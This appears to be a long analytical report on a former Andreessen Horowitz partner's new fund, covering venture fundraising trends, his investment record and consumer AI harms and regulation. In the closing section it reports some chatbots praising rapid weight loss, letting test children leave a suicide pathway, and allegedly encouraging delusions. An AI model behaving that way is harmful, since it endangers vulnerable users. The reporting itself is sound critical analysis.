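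Horowitz bases his case for size on how the market has changed. When he and Andreessen started in 2009, he writes, investors believed that only 15 companies founded in any year would ever reach $100 million in revenue, and that those 15 would produce nearly all the returns, so firms stayed small. He thinks they were right at the time, but a16z has built itself for a world with many more such companies. If he is right, there should also be more of them for a small fund to find. Size becomes a clear advantage only if the companies need huge amounts of money, or if the best founders always choose the best-known firm.

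### Raising the money

LPs have put most of their money into the large firms. According to PitchBook and NVCA, five firms took 73.1% of the money committed to American venture funds in the first quarter of 2026, the next ten took 15.4%, and all the others took 11.5%. Over the first half of the year, a16z raised $14.2 billion across seven funds. Together with Founders Fund and Thrive Capital, it took 48.1% of the total.

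By the end of September the total was $108.5 billion, according to NVCA. Firms on at least their fourth fund raised 88.2% of it, and first-time funds raised about 4.5%. Only 81 first-time funds had closed, compared with 479 in 2022, and 2026 is on course for the lowest count in a decade.

LPs are cautious because they aren't getting much cash back. Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new funds* (2026) attributes a weak 2025 to the same shortage, as investors wanted their old money back before they committed any more. Foley puts recent annual payouts at about 12% of the value of funds' holdings, against a long-run average of 18.7%. LPs with less to commit will usually stay with firms they already know. Axios' *Venture capital is not what it was* (2026) compares this to the old rule that nobody gets fired for buying IBM, and discusses whether LPs will instead look for managers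 who aim for higher returns. It adds that staying with familiar firms might turn out to be the smart choice.

Kim's $100 million target is well above the average of about $60 million that the 81 first-time funds raised. The median for all venture funds that closed in the first half of 2026 was $10.8 million, though a few very large funds pulled the average up to $188.1 million. Foley reports that funds below $50 million made up 67.7% of those that closed but raised only 4% of the money. Kim probably needs some institutional investors, because $100 million is too much to raise from friends and former colleagues alone.

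His background should still help. Stanford and colleagues say many of the newcomers still raising money have similar backgrounds, and they attribute the decline more to cautious LPs than to a lack of credible candidates. Foley advises anyone raising a first fund to have a speciality and make a small number of investments, because LPs want to know "Why you?" Kim has a speciality, but most other investors are avoiding it.

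Decile Group's *Has the fundraising downturn narrative been wrong all along?* (2026) says new managers are raising money well. Decile sells services to such managers, and almost 90% of the commitments it counted in the first half of 2026 went to funds smaller than $15 million. Its sample can't represent the whole market by value if all funds under $50 million raised only 4% of the money. Decile may be right about very small funds, but Kim's planned fund is much larger. *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* (Robbins, 2026) reports that New York overtook the Bay Area in fund closes by newer managers for the first time in 20 years, but a shift between cities doesn't necessarily mean they raised more money overall.

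The median fund that closed in the first half of 2026 took 6.4 months to raise, down from 15.1 months for funds that closed in 2025. Stanford and colleagues think the median fell mostly because many firms have slowed down or given up, leaving established firms that raise quickly. If Kim began raising around the time of the August report, he would close in February 2027 at the 2026 pace or in November 2027 at the 2025 pace. PitchBook and NVCA count a fund only at its final close, so Mido could already have money from its first backers and not appear in their figures.

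## Kim's investments at Andreessen Horowitz, and how much of the record is his

Early backers of Mido will have to judge Kim by his record at a16z, because the new firm has none. His best-known investment there is ElevenLabs, which makes lifelike text-to-speech software. The investment has risen greatly in value on paper. But a16z owns the stake, one of Kim's former colleagues has the board seat, and more than half of the company's revenue comes from large organisations rather than individuals.

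### ElevenLabs

Mati Staniszewski and Piotr Dabkowski, who grew up in Poland with badly dubbed American films, founded ElevenLabs in London in 2022 to make any voice available in any language. In January 2023 they launched a product that could clone a voice from a 30-second clip. By June more than a million people had registered and made over ten years' worth of audio, according to *Investing in ElevenLabs* (Li, Kim and Moore, 2023), the post announcing a16z's first investment. Most of the users the post describes were independent authors, podcasters and game developers, though a few companies, such as the audiobook service Storytel, had also signed up.

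That first investment was part of a $19 million Series A. Latham & Watkins (2023), a law firm that worked on the deal, names a16z, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross as co-leads. The same three led the Series B seven months later, as ElevenLabs announced at the time. Press accounts of Kim's record usually leave out the later rounds, but a16z also co-led the Series C with ICONIQ Growth, according to ElevenLabs (2025). Sequoia led the Series D.

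| Date | Transaction | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | First round | $2m | $9m |
| June 2023 | Series A | $19m | about $100m |
| January 2024 | Series B | $80m | $1.1bn |
| January 2025 | Series C | $180m | $3.3bn |
| September 2025 | Sale of staff shares | $100m | $6.6bn |
| February 2026 | Series D | $500m | $11bn |
| September 2026 | Sale of existing shares | $300m | $22bn |

The Series A valuation is a PitchBook estimate reported in *Another AI unicorn?* (Confino, 2024), and the $1.1 billion figure comes from an unnamed person quoted there. The size of the first round is the $781 million total that ElevenLabs (2026) gave in February, minus the later rounds.

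Bloomberg reported in late November that ElevenLabs was in early talks to raise money at a $33 billion valuation, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ElevenLabs is in early talks to raise at a $33B valuation*. The round would start in the first quarter of 2027. Nobody has agreed to anything yet, so $22 billion is the latest price anyone has paid.

A hypothetical $2 million invested in the Series A gives a sense of the gain. If the $100 million valuation included the new money, that cheque bought 2% of the company. The next three rounds sold about 7.3%, 5.5% and 4.5% of it, which leaves

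2% × 0.927 × 0.945 × 0.955 = 1.67%,

or $368 million at September's valuation. (New shares for employees would reduce this somewhat.) A $100 million fund needs about $350 million to triple its backers' money, so one cheque like this would be enough even if every other company in the fund failed.

The average dollar that a16z put into ElevenLabs has grown much less, because the firm kept buying at higher prices. On the same assumptions, a dollar from the Series A is now worth $184 on paper, one from the Series B about $18, one from the Series C about $6 and one from the Series D $2. In the Series D, a16z bought more than it needed to keep its percentage stake steady. The firm hasn't published how much it invested in each round. A small fund like Mido would mostly be limited to its first investment in a company, which earns the best multiple but is hard to secure.

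The company already had a million registered users at the time of the first cheque, in the Series A, when investors paid roughly 11 times the first round's valuation. Kim later wrote about this sort of momentum, and he deserves some credit for acting on it before the price rose another elevenfold. But the investment isn't much evidence that he can choose companies at the seed stage, when they may have no users.

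Revenue has grown quickly too. ElevenLabs ended 2025 with more than $330 million of ARR, which had reportedly risen to $600 million by July 2026 (Dina, 2026, *ElevenLabs' CEO on $600m revenue and the AI labs*). In November one person told Bloomberg that it had reached $700 million. If so, ARR has slightly more than doubled since the end of 2025, while the valuation under discussion is three times February's. Investors paid about $33 for each dollar of ARR in February and would now pay $47. At February's ratio, the company would be worth about $23 billion, close to September's price.

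### Is it a consumer company?

Large organisations now provide 55% of ElevenLabs' revenue, according to the company's announcement of its September share sale (ElevenLabs, 2026). Its fastest-growing product, ElevenAgents, runs voice agents that answer calls for customers such as Deutsche Telekom, the insurer Admiral and the government of Greece. The agents handle more than 15 million conversations a week, three times as many as in February, and the product's ARR has more than tripled. ElevenLabs sells the agents to organisations, even though most of the callers are individuals.

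The other 45% would be about $270 million a year on ARR of $600 million, which would be a great success for a consumer company. Some of that revenue certainly comes from consumers, because ElevenLabs ranked tenth in a16z's list by American card spending. But some must come from developers and small businesses, and ElevenLabs doesn't publish a finer split.

Individuals tried ElevenLabs before businesses did, and anyone who bought shares in 2023 gained from both groups. ElevenLabs is therefore decent evidence for backing tools that creative people adopt early and companies pay for later, which fits Kim's interest in prosumer products. It is much weaker evidence that ordinary household spending can make a small AI company worth billions.

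ElevenLabs also differs from the companies Mido is supposed to look for. TNW says Kim is betting on startups that build on "cheap, abundant intelligence" and don't race to supply it. ElevenLabs is a supplier. It trains its own voice models and sells access to them to firms including Meta and Salesforce. Owning its models gives it some protection that an app built on a rented model lacks, but it also has to compete with much larger AI companies for researchers. *‘Let our people share in some of the value’* (Dina, 2026) reports that Staniszewski gave this competition as a reason for September's share sale.

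### The other investments

Kim's a16z profile names eleven companies. BeReal is the one with a well-documented sale, and it isn't an AI company.

| Company | Product | Kim's documented role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Synthetic voices | Board observer | $22bn on paper |
| Function Health | Health testing by subscription | Board observer | No known exit |
| Partiful | Party invitations | Board member | No known exit |
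| Captions, now Mirage | Video editing and generation | Observer, later board member | No known exit |
| BeReal | Photo-sharing app | Board member | Sold in 2024 for €500m |

Board members vote on major decisions, such as whether to replace the chief executive or sell the company, while observers can attend meetings and speak but can't vote. Observers can still be very influential, especially if the founders like them, so the title is only a rough guide to how much work Kim did.

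BeReal asks its users to post an unedited photo once a day, at a time they can't choose. According to Renbarger (2024), in *Consumer Investors Still Searching for an AI Breakthrough*, it was perhaps the biggest consumer breakthrough of its time by downloads, but the French games company Voodoo bought it in June 2024 for slightly less than its last valuation. Investors from that last round would have roughly got their money back, while anyone who bought earlier at a much lower price could have made a good profit. Kim backed a product that millions of people wanted, but a16z's return isn't public, so it's unclear how much money he made for the firm.

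Captions, now called Mirage, is the investment for which Kim deserves the most personal credit. He had met one of its founders, Gaurav Misra, at Snap, where Misra built and led the design engineering team. In *Investing in Captions*, Kim (2023) recalled that Misra and his co-founder, Dwight Churchill, were the first founders he backed after joining a16z in 2020. An older profile of Kim for the Slush conference lists him as an observer at Captions, and a16z later listed him on the company's board, so his role seems to have grown.

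The main public claim about Kim's role in the Function Health investment comes from podcast notes on Poddtoppen, which credit him with leading "pivotal rounds" at Function Health and ElevenLabs. Neither Function Health nor Partiful has published the value of a16z's stake, so outsiders can't calculate its return. Kim also led a16z's investment in Cluely, whose product has so far been less impressive than its publicity.

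These profiles are incomplete. The Slush page lists Kim as a board member of Snackpass, a food-ordering company, but his later a16z profile leaves it out. A colleague may have taken over the seat, or Snackpass may not count as consumer AI. Still, investors choose what goes in their profiles, and struggling companies are the easiest to leave out. The results of Uncommon Projects, Kim's earlier seed fund, would be a more useful guide to Mido than most of these investments, but they don't seem to be public.

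Very few of the known gains have been turned into cash. Dina writes that existing investors sold shares alongside employees in ElevenLabs's September share sale, but ElevenLabs calls it an employee offer and names a16z among the buyers. There is no public sign that a16z has sold any ElevenLabs shares. Staniszewski wants ElevenLabs ready for a stock market listing in two to two and a half years, so a16z's backers may wait until 2028 or 2029 for most of their money.

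Mido's backers won't get any of the returns from these investments, because the shares belong to a16z's funds. Kim may still receive part of a16z's profit, since departing partners often keep carry they have already earned, but his terms are private. He can take with him whatever he learned, his relationships with founders, and his claim to have made the investments.

### Who gets the credit

Two people at a16z have a public claim to the ElevenLabs investment. The notes on Poddtoppen advertise the "legendary story" of how Kim got on a flight to London in under 90 minutes to sign the deal. A segment of Sourcery's interview covers his pursuit of the company "across the globe". TNW calls the investment his standout bet.

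But the a16z partner on the ElevenLabs board is Jennifer Li, according to the firm's staff page, *Jennifer Li*. She is a general partner on the infrastructure team, a more senior title than Kim's. *Inside a16z's $1.7B Infrastructure Bet*, a GTMnow podcast episode, credits her with backing the company from Series A to Series D and seeing the potential of voice AI before anyone else. The original announcement, which a16z filed under "Enterprise" rather than "Consumer", carried the names of Li, Kim and Justine Moore.

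Both stories could be true. Kim may have persuaded the founders to take a16z's money while Li studied the technology and then helped oversee the company. Podcast notes are also poor evidence, since hosts have an incentive to make their guests sound important.

Martin Casado, who leads Li's team, thinks the argument is outdated. Cursor and OpenRouter, which his team had backed, were sold within four days of each other in August 2026. OpenRouter returned more than 50 times the investment in two years, and various investors soon tried to claim credit. Casado told Dotan (2026), in *A16z’s Martin Casado*, that individual venture capitalists claiming deals is "a historical relic". He said he had done almost 200 deals and couldn't think of one in which other people weren't "absolutely instrumental" in finding the company, choosing it, checking it or closing the deal.

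He is surely right that nobody does a large deal alone, but some of the people a deal needs can be harder to replace than others. If any of twenty colleagues could have checked ElevenLabs' accounts, but only Kim could have won over its founders, his contribution was harder to replace. If the founders wanted a16z and didn't care who represented it, the firm deserves most of the credit.

Casado's own firm has to judge who contributed what all the time, including when it decides whom to promote. When a16z promoted Li in 2024, Casado (2024), in *Jennifer Li*, called her "one of the most impactful investors in the firm" and a key partner on deals that included ElevenLabs. Upstarts Media reports that established investors at a16z can write cheques unilaterally, which is hard to reconcile with Casado's view that modern venture doesn't rest on individual decisions. It isn't clear whether Kim had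 that power.

Both Andreessen Horowitz and Kim have a financial interest in who gets credit for his investments. If the firm is responsible for their success, it loses little when people leave, and its backers have no reason to follow them. Kim needs the success to have depended on him, or at least needs his backers to believe it did.

The argument also treats two questions as one: whether a16z would have won ElevenLabs without Kim, and whether Kim would have won it without a16z. The first matters to a16z, but only the second matters to someone thinking of backing Mido. The Series A offers a little evidence on the second. Friedman and Gross co-led the round under their own names, so the founders were willing to take money from people without a giant firm behind them. But Friedman had run GitHub, the site where most of the world's programmers store their code, and few investors have a reputation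 like that. Kim didn't in 2023, though he is better known now, largely because of ElevenLabs.

Captions is a clearer case, because Kim knew Misra before either of them had anything to do with a16z, so the firm's size can't explain their relationship. But a16z supplied the money, and its name may have helped Captions hire people and attract later investors, so some of the success credited to Kim may be partly due to the firm.

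### Does skill move with the investor?

Economists can separate an investor's skill from her firm's contribution by tracking what happens when investors change jobs. If an investor does well at a famous firm and her investments do just as well after she moves to an obscure one, the skill was probably hers. The famous firm probably deserves the credit if her results fall to the level of her new colleagues'. One move proves almost nothing because luck plays such a large part, but with enough moves, a statistical model can estimate how much of performance comes from the investor and how much from the firm.

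In *Is the VC Partnership More than the Sum of its Partners?* (Journal of Finance, 2015), Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf separated the partner's contribution from the firm's by following individual venture capitalists' investments over time and between firms. They estimated that the partner's own ability is two to five times as important as the firm's organisation in explaining performance. Partners investing at the same firm at the same time also differed in skill and in how their companies tended to exit, which shouldn't happen if the firm alone determined the results.

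This is the best evidence against Casado's position, but it's easy to read too much into it. A ratio of two to one means that the person accounts for two-thirds of whatever the person and the firm explain together, and five to one means five-sixths. Neither ratio measures how much of a given result the two explain. Venture returns are so lopsided that much must depend on luck and the founders.

Changing jobs isn't random either. An investor may leave because her best relationships are about to lead to good investments, or because a better firm wants to hire her. Those who do badly may leave the industry and have no later investments to measure. Someone who moves between established firms also has colleagues, a brand and money for later rounds at the new firm, most of which Kim would lack at first.

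Researchers also have to decide whose deal each investment was, and they usually go by who took the board seat. By that rule, ElevenLabs would be Li's and BeReal would be Kim's. Such a study can't settle the dispute over ElevenLabs, because the researchers have to credit the deal to someone before they begin.

The venture industry has also changed since Ewens and Rhodes-Kropf published their paper, when a firm that could raise $15 billion at once would have seemed absurd. If winning a deal now depends in large part on being able to promise $500 million later, the firm may matter more than it did then. Casado could therefore be right about 2026 even if he is wrong about the period they studied.

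Even if the person matters most, Kim might not be especially good. The pages that a16z and Slush have published connect him with at least 14 companies. On the generous assumption from the fund example that one seed company in 100 reaches $7.3 billion, about one in 300 reaches $22 billion. An investor who picked 14 companies at random would then have a chance of

1 − (299/300)¹⁴ ≈ 4.6%

of holding at least one ElevenLabs. Out of 100 such investors, four or five would have one, and those are the ones whom journalists would call stars.

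That doesn't make the success meaningless. Suppose a skilled investor is three times as likely to find such a company each time. The chance over 14 companies rises to about 13%. A backer who began by thinking that one in four investors of Kim's background was skilled should, after seeing an ElevenLabs in the portfolio, raise that to

(0.25 × 0.13) ÷ (0.25 × 0.13 + 0.75 × 0.046) ≈ 49%.

So one enormous winner raises Kim's odds from low to roughly even. The real figure should probably be lower, because he often invested after the seed stage, when more companies go on to succeed, and he shared the ElevenLabs decision with at least two colleagues. Backers would learn far more from a second winner than from another rise in ElevenLabs' valuation, which would reflect the same success. Captions, Partiful and Function Health are the obvious candidates.

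### Others who left

Results from others who left a16z to start their own funds would help, but most of the recent departures are too new to have any. The best documented is Sumeet Singh, whose $30 million Worldbuild fund is less than a third the size of Kim's target. He left because he liked working with companies at their earliest stage and thought he needed a different kind of firm to do it. He publishes essays on where technology is heading, partly so that founders know how he thinks before they meet him.

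Sumeet Singh's early record shows how an investor's relationships with founders can survive a change of firm. He had previously backed the founders of four of Worldbuild's companies. One of them, Paul Klein of Browserbase, told Upstarts Media that Singh was the first person he called about every funding round. Another company, SF Compute, runs a marketplace for AI computing and couldn't find investors in 2025 despite strong sales. Singh worked on the pitch with its co-founder, Evan Conrad, and introduced him to Wing Venture Capital, which co-led a $40 million round that November. Conrad said Singh was one of the people who "swarmed around us" when things weren't going well.

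A small fund's supporters hope for this result, and it didn't take a large firm's staff. But the $40 million came from other investors, so it's a gain on paper. Upstarts Media also chose Singh because he was doing well, and its article includes no failures.

Anjney Midha has gone in nearly the opposite direction. He joined a16z in 2023, after working at Discord and leading the formation of a seed fund at Kleiner Perkins, according to a16z's *Anjney Midha*. His new organisation, AMP, aims to coordinate the global supply of computing power and only partly resembles a venture firm. A source told Upstarts Media that its fund had received "billions of dollars of interest", but investors may not commit that much. AMP would be a poor comparison for Mido even if they did.

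Other departing a16z investors gave Upstarts Media reasons that sound more like Kim's likely ones. They wanted to move faster, keep a bigger share of the profit, and be free to back companies that their colleagues might find unfashionable. Michelle Volz, who also left to start a firm, thinks the number of founders among a16z's alumni reflects well on it, because strong organisations lose people to new ventures rather than to competitors. She may be right, but that number doesn't show whether the ventures make money.

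The precedent for consumer investors is less encouraging. Renbarger reported that several left their firms or gave up in 2024 after few exits and a long wait for a hit. Anne Lee Skates left a16z and began raising her own fund. Magdalena Kala, who ran a consumer crypto fund called Double Down, stopped making new investments. Funds like Kala's tend to be left out of discussions of how well new managers do, because the managers still available for interviews are the ones who raised a second fund.

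Stephanie Zhan's old firm, Sequoia, is backing her new fund, an advantage few of the others have. A former employer has seen how an investor argues for a deal, which companies she wanted to back but missed, and who did the work on the successful ones. Its money is therefore a much better reference than a friendly farewell post. There has been no report of a16z investing in Mido. Many firms don't back people who leave to compete with them, so this doesn't reflect badly on Kim, but his backers will have to work out for themselves how much credit he deserves for the ElevenLabs investment.

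## Harm from consumer AI products, and the rules on them

Critics of a16z's consumer investments say that investors profit from AI products while the products harm users and sometimes people who have never used them. Kim's portfolio at the firm included a mental-health chatbot, a site that hosted tens of thousands of tools for making deepfakes, and a company whose software can copy almost anyone's voice. New laws on such products could also reduce a small fund's returns by costing a startup much of its seed money.

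### The Midas Project's survey

The broadest criticism comes from Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy* (2026), a survey of 18 a16z investments, he accuses the firm of funding products that deceive or exploit people while spending tens of millions of dollars to influence the rules on those products. The firm didn't respond to his request for comment.

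Johnston chose what he calls the firm's "most notorious investments", and he acknowledges that they aren't a cross-section of its portfolio. His survey shows some of what a16z has been willing to fund, but it can't show how often the firm backs harmful companies or whether other venture firms do so less often.

Two of the survey's opening descriptions match companies Kim backed. The company that wants to normalise cheating matches Cluely, which used that aim as its slogan until it changed its business, and the platform with thousands of deepfake models is Civitai. Much of the rest has no public connection to Kim. Doublespeed, for example, uses thousands of phones to run fake social media accounts that pass off AI-generated advertising as posts by real people. It received $1 million from a16z's Speedrun programme and advertised itself as "the only VC-backed bot farm in America".

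### Civitai

Civitai is a site where people share AI models that make images. Many of the models are small add-on files that let a general image generator reproduce a particular style, object or person. a16z lists Civitai among Kim's investments in creative tools, though his profile mentions no board seat there.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a paper by Will Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford, identified nearly 35,000 add-ons that let AI image generators copy real people, mostly on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*. About 96% of the add-ons targeted women, from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Someone with a powerful home computer can make one from 20 photos in 15 minutes.

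These findings support most of Johnston's charge. Many of the creators signalled that they meant their add-ons for sexual images of women who had not agreed to them. But an add-on for an actress can also produce an ordinary portrait, and a download doesn't show what the user made with it.

404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* describes a Civitai feature that let users offer rewards for an AI model of a chosen person, in a virtual currency they could buy with real money. Many of the requests were for celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women, and at least one was for a private person with no significant online presence.

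Johnston's most serious charge, that people used the platform's models to sexualise children, has some support from separate reporting. In December 2023, 404 Media reported on internal documents from OctoML, which supplied Civitai with computing power. OctoML staff had found generated images that they thought "could be categorized as child pornography". OctoML then stopped working with Civitai.

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models and images of real people, after pressure from payment companies and with new laws on the way. Its card processor still dropped it that month. People who had already downloaded the files can still use them on their own computers, and MIT Technology Review reported in January 2026 that some older requests and files were still on the site.

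Civitai benefits hobbyists and artists by letting them find thousands of visual styles for free and run them without a subscription. The site's popularity suggests that people value this, but no study seems to have measured the benefit.

### Slingshot AI

Slingshot AI makes Ash, a chatbot that talks to people about their problems by voice or text and remembers what they tell it. The company launched Ash as a free app in July 2025 after testing it with 50,000 people, and had raised $93 million from investors including a16z, according to its *Slingshot Launches Ash, the First AI Designed for Therapy* (2025). Tech Brew (2025) reported that Ash is a general model with extra training on therapy data, and that clinicians write example answers for it.

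The case for such a product is that therapists are scarce and expensive, and people already confide in ChatGPT. Slingshot AI compared Ash with an unnamed general chatbot in slides for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in America. In the example, a user writes that they have lost their job and their partner, and asks for the tallest building in Chicago. The general chatbot offers sympathy, then gives the building's name and height. Ash first asks whether the user is thinking of hurting themselves. Slingshot chose the example, but it illustrates why specialised training might help.

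Most of the evidence on Ash itself comes from *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Hull and Zhang work for Slingshot, and their co-authors are at two universities. The team followed 305 American adults with at least moderate symptoms of depression or anxiety, recruited through adverts on Meta's platforms.

| Average score | Start | 6 weeks | 10 weeks |
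|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (0 to 27) | 15.5 | 10.8 | 10.2 |
| Anxiety (0 to 21) | 13.1 | 9.5 | 9.4 |
| People the user can depend on | 1.84 | 2.17 | 2.18 |

On both measures, the average user ended up close to a score of 10, the usual threshold for moderate depression or anxiety. About 48% of the users barely improved, 42% improved gradually and just under 10% improved quickly.

The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the improvement Ash caused. People tend to look for help when they feel worst, and many would have felt better ten weeks later without it. The researchers started with 1,808 user records and kept only people who had answered at least one later questionnaire, so anyone who tried Ash, disliked it and never came back is missing from the results.

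Hull and colleagues argue that the improvement was larger than placebo effects and natural recovery could explain. They also compare their effect size for depression, 0.93, with 0.61 for psychotherapy. But the psychotherapy figure comes from trials with control groups, so it excludes improvement that would have happened anyway, while the figure for Ash includes it. Hull and colleagues themselves call for randomised trials. The Hemingway Report's *Reflections on Slingshot's Real World Study*, by a consultant to Slingshot, also says the study can't show that Ash caused the improvement.

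The safety results are encouraging but limited. Automated filters flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions for a possible crisis, and clinicians confirmed that Ash had pointed each of those users to human help. The researchers then checked 1,200 random sessions and found no crises that the filters had missed. That result is compatible with a missed crisis in up to about 1 in 400 sessions, or about 19 across all 7,493. The study also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, who are among those most at risk when a chatbot makes a mistake.

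Slingshot claims more in its marketing than the paper reports. On the App Store, it says that people who use Ash a few times a week or more gain "about one more meaningful real-world relationship" on average. In the study, the average number of people a user could depend on rose by 0.34. The claim could be true of the heaviest users, but the app may not be the cause, because people with more energy for friendships may also have more energy for the app.

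Other chatbots have done well in better-designed studies. Therabot users improved significantly in a trial of 106 people, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), though humans monitored every conversation. *Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which distressed university students became less anxious and depressed. Chatbots can probably help some people, but there seems to be no controlled trial of Ash. ClearHealthCosts (August 2026) still described the 2025 study as the company's evidence of safety.

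Tests of rival apps are more worrying. For Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps*, researchers posed as children aged 8 to 15 and had more than 3,100 exchanges with five products, not including Ash. Wysa, which has six million users, praised rapid weight loss and let test accounts leave its suicide pathway after a single denial. Two school-based services did much better because they put people in charge of emergencies. In simulated crises, a staff member phoned the child's guardian within 15 minutes. Such staffing would be hard to pay for with a $10 subscription.

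Regulation has already reduced Slingshot's market. The company blocked users in Illinois after the state banned AI therapy in August 2025. *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda* (Shastri, 2025) quotes its message to those users, which referred to "misguided legislation". In January 2026 Slingshot withdrew Ash from the United Kingdom over concerns about breaking the rules there, according to Aguilar (2026). British law requires an independent assessment of medium- and high-risk medical devices, including software, before they go on sale, according to the UK government.

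In the United States, Slingshot wants the FDA to treat Ash as a "general wellness" product, which would spare it most device rules. That is awkward because Slingshot launched Ash as "the first AI designed for therapy", though Ash now tells people who ask that it isn't a therapist. Slingshot may still get much of what it wants. The FDA announced lighter oversight of digital health products in January 2026, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Introduces New Rules For Wearables And AI-Enabled Devices*.

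### ElevenLabs

Within days of ElevenLabs launching its voice cloning tool in January 2023, people on the forum 4chan were using it to imitate celebrities reading racist and violent scripts. ElevenLabs responded by limiting voice cloning to paying customers, whom it could trace more easily.

A year later, thousands of New Hampshire voters got a call in which a fake Joe Biden urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Pindrop, a company that detects synthetic audio, concluded that the caller had probably used ElevenLabs, and Bloomberg reported that ElevenLabs had suspended the account responsible. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, $6 million but did not fine ElevenLabs.

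ElevenLabs now blocks clones of some politicians and celebrities, offers a tool that checks whether a recording came from its software, and asks people who want its highest-quality clones to prove that the voice is theirs. The basic version was easier to abuse. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning companies in March 2025 and found that four, including ElevenLabs, only asked customers to tick a box confirming that they had the right to copy a voice, a check that a fraudster can pass by lying. The detection tool helps investigators afterwards, but it does little for someone who has just heard what sounds like their daughter asking for money.

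The benefits of ElevenLabs are easier to see than those of Civitai. The company gives free voice clones to people who are losing their speech to illness. In 2024, Congresswoman Jennifer Wexton, who had a degenerative brain disease, addressed the House of Representatives in a synthetic version of her old voice. No public estimate shows how common good or harmful uses are, so nobody can compare the two precisely.

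### American rules

The United States has no single law on consumer chatbots, so a new company has to comply with laws that vary by state. Shastri and Quartz (2026) describe several of them, and California has added its own.

| State | What the law does | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Bans AI products that claim to provide mental-health treatment | $10,000 |
| Nevada | Bans the same kind of product | $15,000 |
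| Utah | Makes therapy chatbots disclose that they are AI and protect health data | $5,000 |
| New York | Makes companion chatbots detect signs of self-harm, refer users to a crisis line and remind them every three hours that they are talking to a machine | $15,000 a day |
| California | Sets similar duties for companion chatbots, with extra protection for children | Users can sue for $1,000 per violation, or more if they lost more |

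A single fine wouldn't ruin most startups, but 3,700 violations in California, at $1,000 each, would use up a typical $3.7 million seed round. Utah protects companies that file a thorough safety policy from claims that they practised therapy without a licence.

It can be hard to tell which products these laws cover. AEI's *Illinois bans AI therapy* reports that the Illinois law bans services that "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, and asks whether that could include a mood-tracking journal. Meditation apps such as Calm are exempt, according to Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025). Slingshot has a fair complaint that ChatGPT may escape the ban because it doesn't market itself as a therapist, while a smaller app with more safeguards is caught.

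Earkick, a small company with a cartoon panda chatbot, illustrates the confusion. It initially avoided the word "therapist", adopted it because users were searching for it, then dropped it in September 2025 as the new laws arrived. It stayed open in Illinois because its chief executive found the law "very muddy". By the end of April 2026 the app, which had more than 250,000 users by the company's count, had disappeared from Apple's store without explanation. Woebot, which made an older therapy chatbot, had closed its main product the year before. Its founder blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting regulators' demands (Aguilar, 2025, *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation*).

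The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices without a special AI law. In September 2025 it asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, how they test for harm to children and teenagers. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the FTC had also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations. A startup is a less obvious target, but it must still be able to support its advertising claims, and one like Ash's "one more relationship" would get close attention. The FTC also enforces the Take It Down Act of 2025, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images, including AI-generated ones, after a valid request from the person shown. Any startup that hosts users' pictures needs staff or software to meet that deadline.

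On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". No court has ruled on the claims. If the states win, any company that calls its chatbot safe could face similar suits, and few seed-stage companies could afford to defend eight such suits.

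### European rules

A startup that wants European customers must first comply with data protection law. Companies usually need explicit consent to use information about someone's health, and must assess the risks before they start. The requirements are strict, but a consumer health chatbot can meet them, according to Ali Vaziri in the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Ali Vaziri comments for Vogue Business on AI health chatbots* (2026). The maximum fine for breaking the law is €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

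The EU's AI Act requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a machine and to label deepfakes. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of revenue. For small companies the maximum is whichever is lower, so a startup with €2 million in revenue could be fined up to €60,000. A product that claims to treat an illness may also count as a medical device, and the clinical evidence for that could easily cost more than the fine.

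*The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024), by Kim's former bosses, calls bad government policy the biggest threat to startups. They have a point about fixed costs. If lawyers and safety tests cost $300,000, a startup with $3.7 million would spend 8% of its money on them, while the cost to OpenAI would be negligible. But a law that imposes these costs may also protect a careful startup from a careless rival that would otherwise launch sooner and charge less. Kim told Sourcery that regulation tends to lag behind the technology, and he supported protection for critical uses but opposed heavy-handed rules.

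### What an early investor can do

An investor has the most influence before signing. Kim could decline to back a company whose product's main use is harmful, or ask for evidence that a risky product is safe enough to launch. He could also write conditions into the deal, such as a budget for outside testing and a duty to report serious incidents to investors. But a founder with several offers can refuse and take money from an investor who asks for less.

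If Kim got a board seat after investing, he could vote against a dangerous launch. A fund that owns 9.7% of a company may not get a seat, but buying the whole seed round would improve its chances. By backing fewer companies with larger cheques, Kim would have more say over each.

His financial incentives could still favour taking risks. Suppose a startup has a 5% chance of selling for $500 million, which would bring a seed fund $24 million. The stake is worth 0.05 × $24 million = $1.2 million on average. Launching an untested product raises the chance of that sale to 7%, but also brings a 10% chance of a scandal that destroys the company first. The stake is now worth

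0.90 × 0.07 × $24 million ≈ $1.5 million.

The fund gains from the gamble because it can't lose more than it invested, and the calculation doesn't count the harm the product does to people. If the chance of ruin were 30%, the gamble would instead leave the stake worth slightly less than before. Strict laws and nervous payment companies can therefore make caution more profitable by raising that chance.

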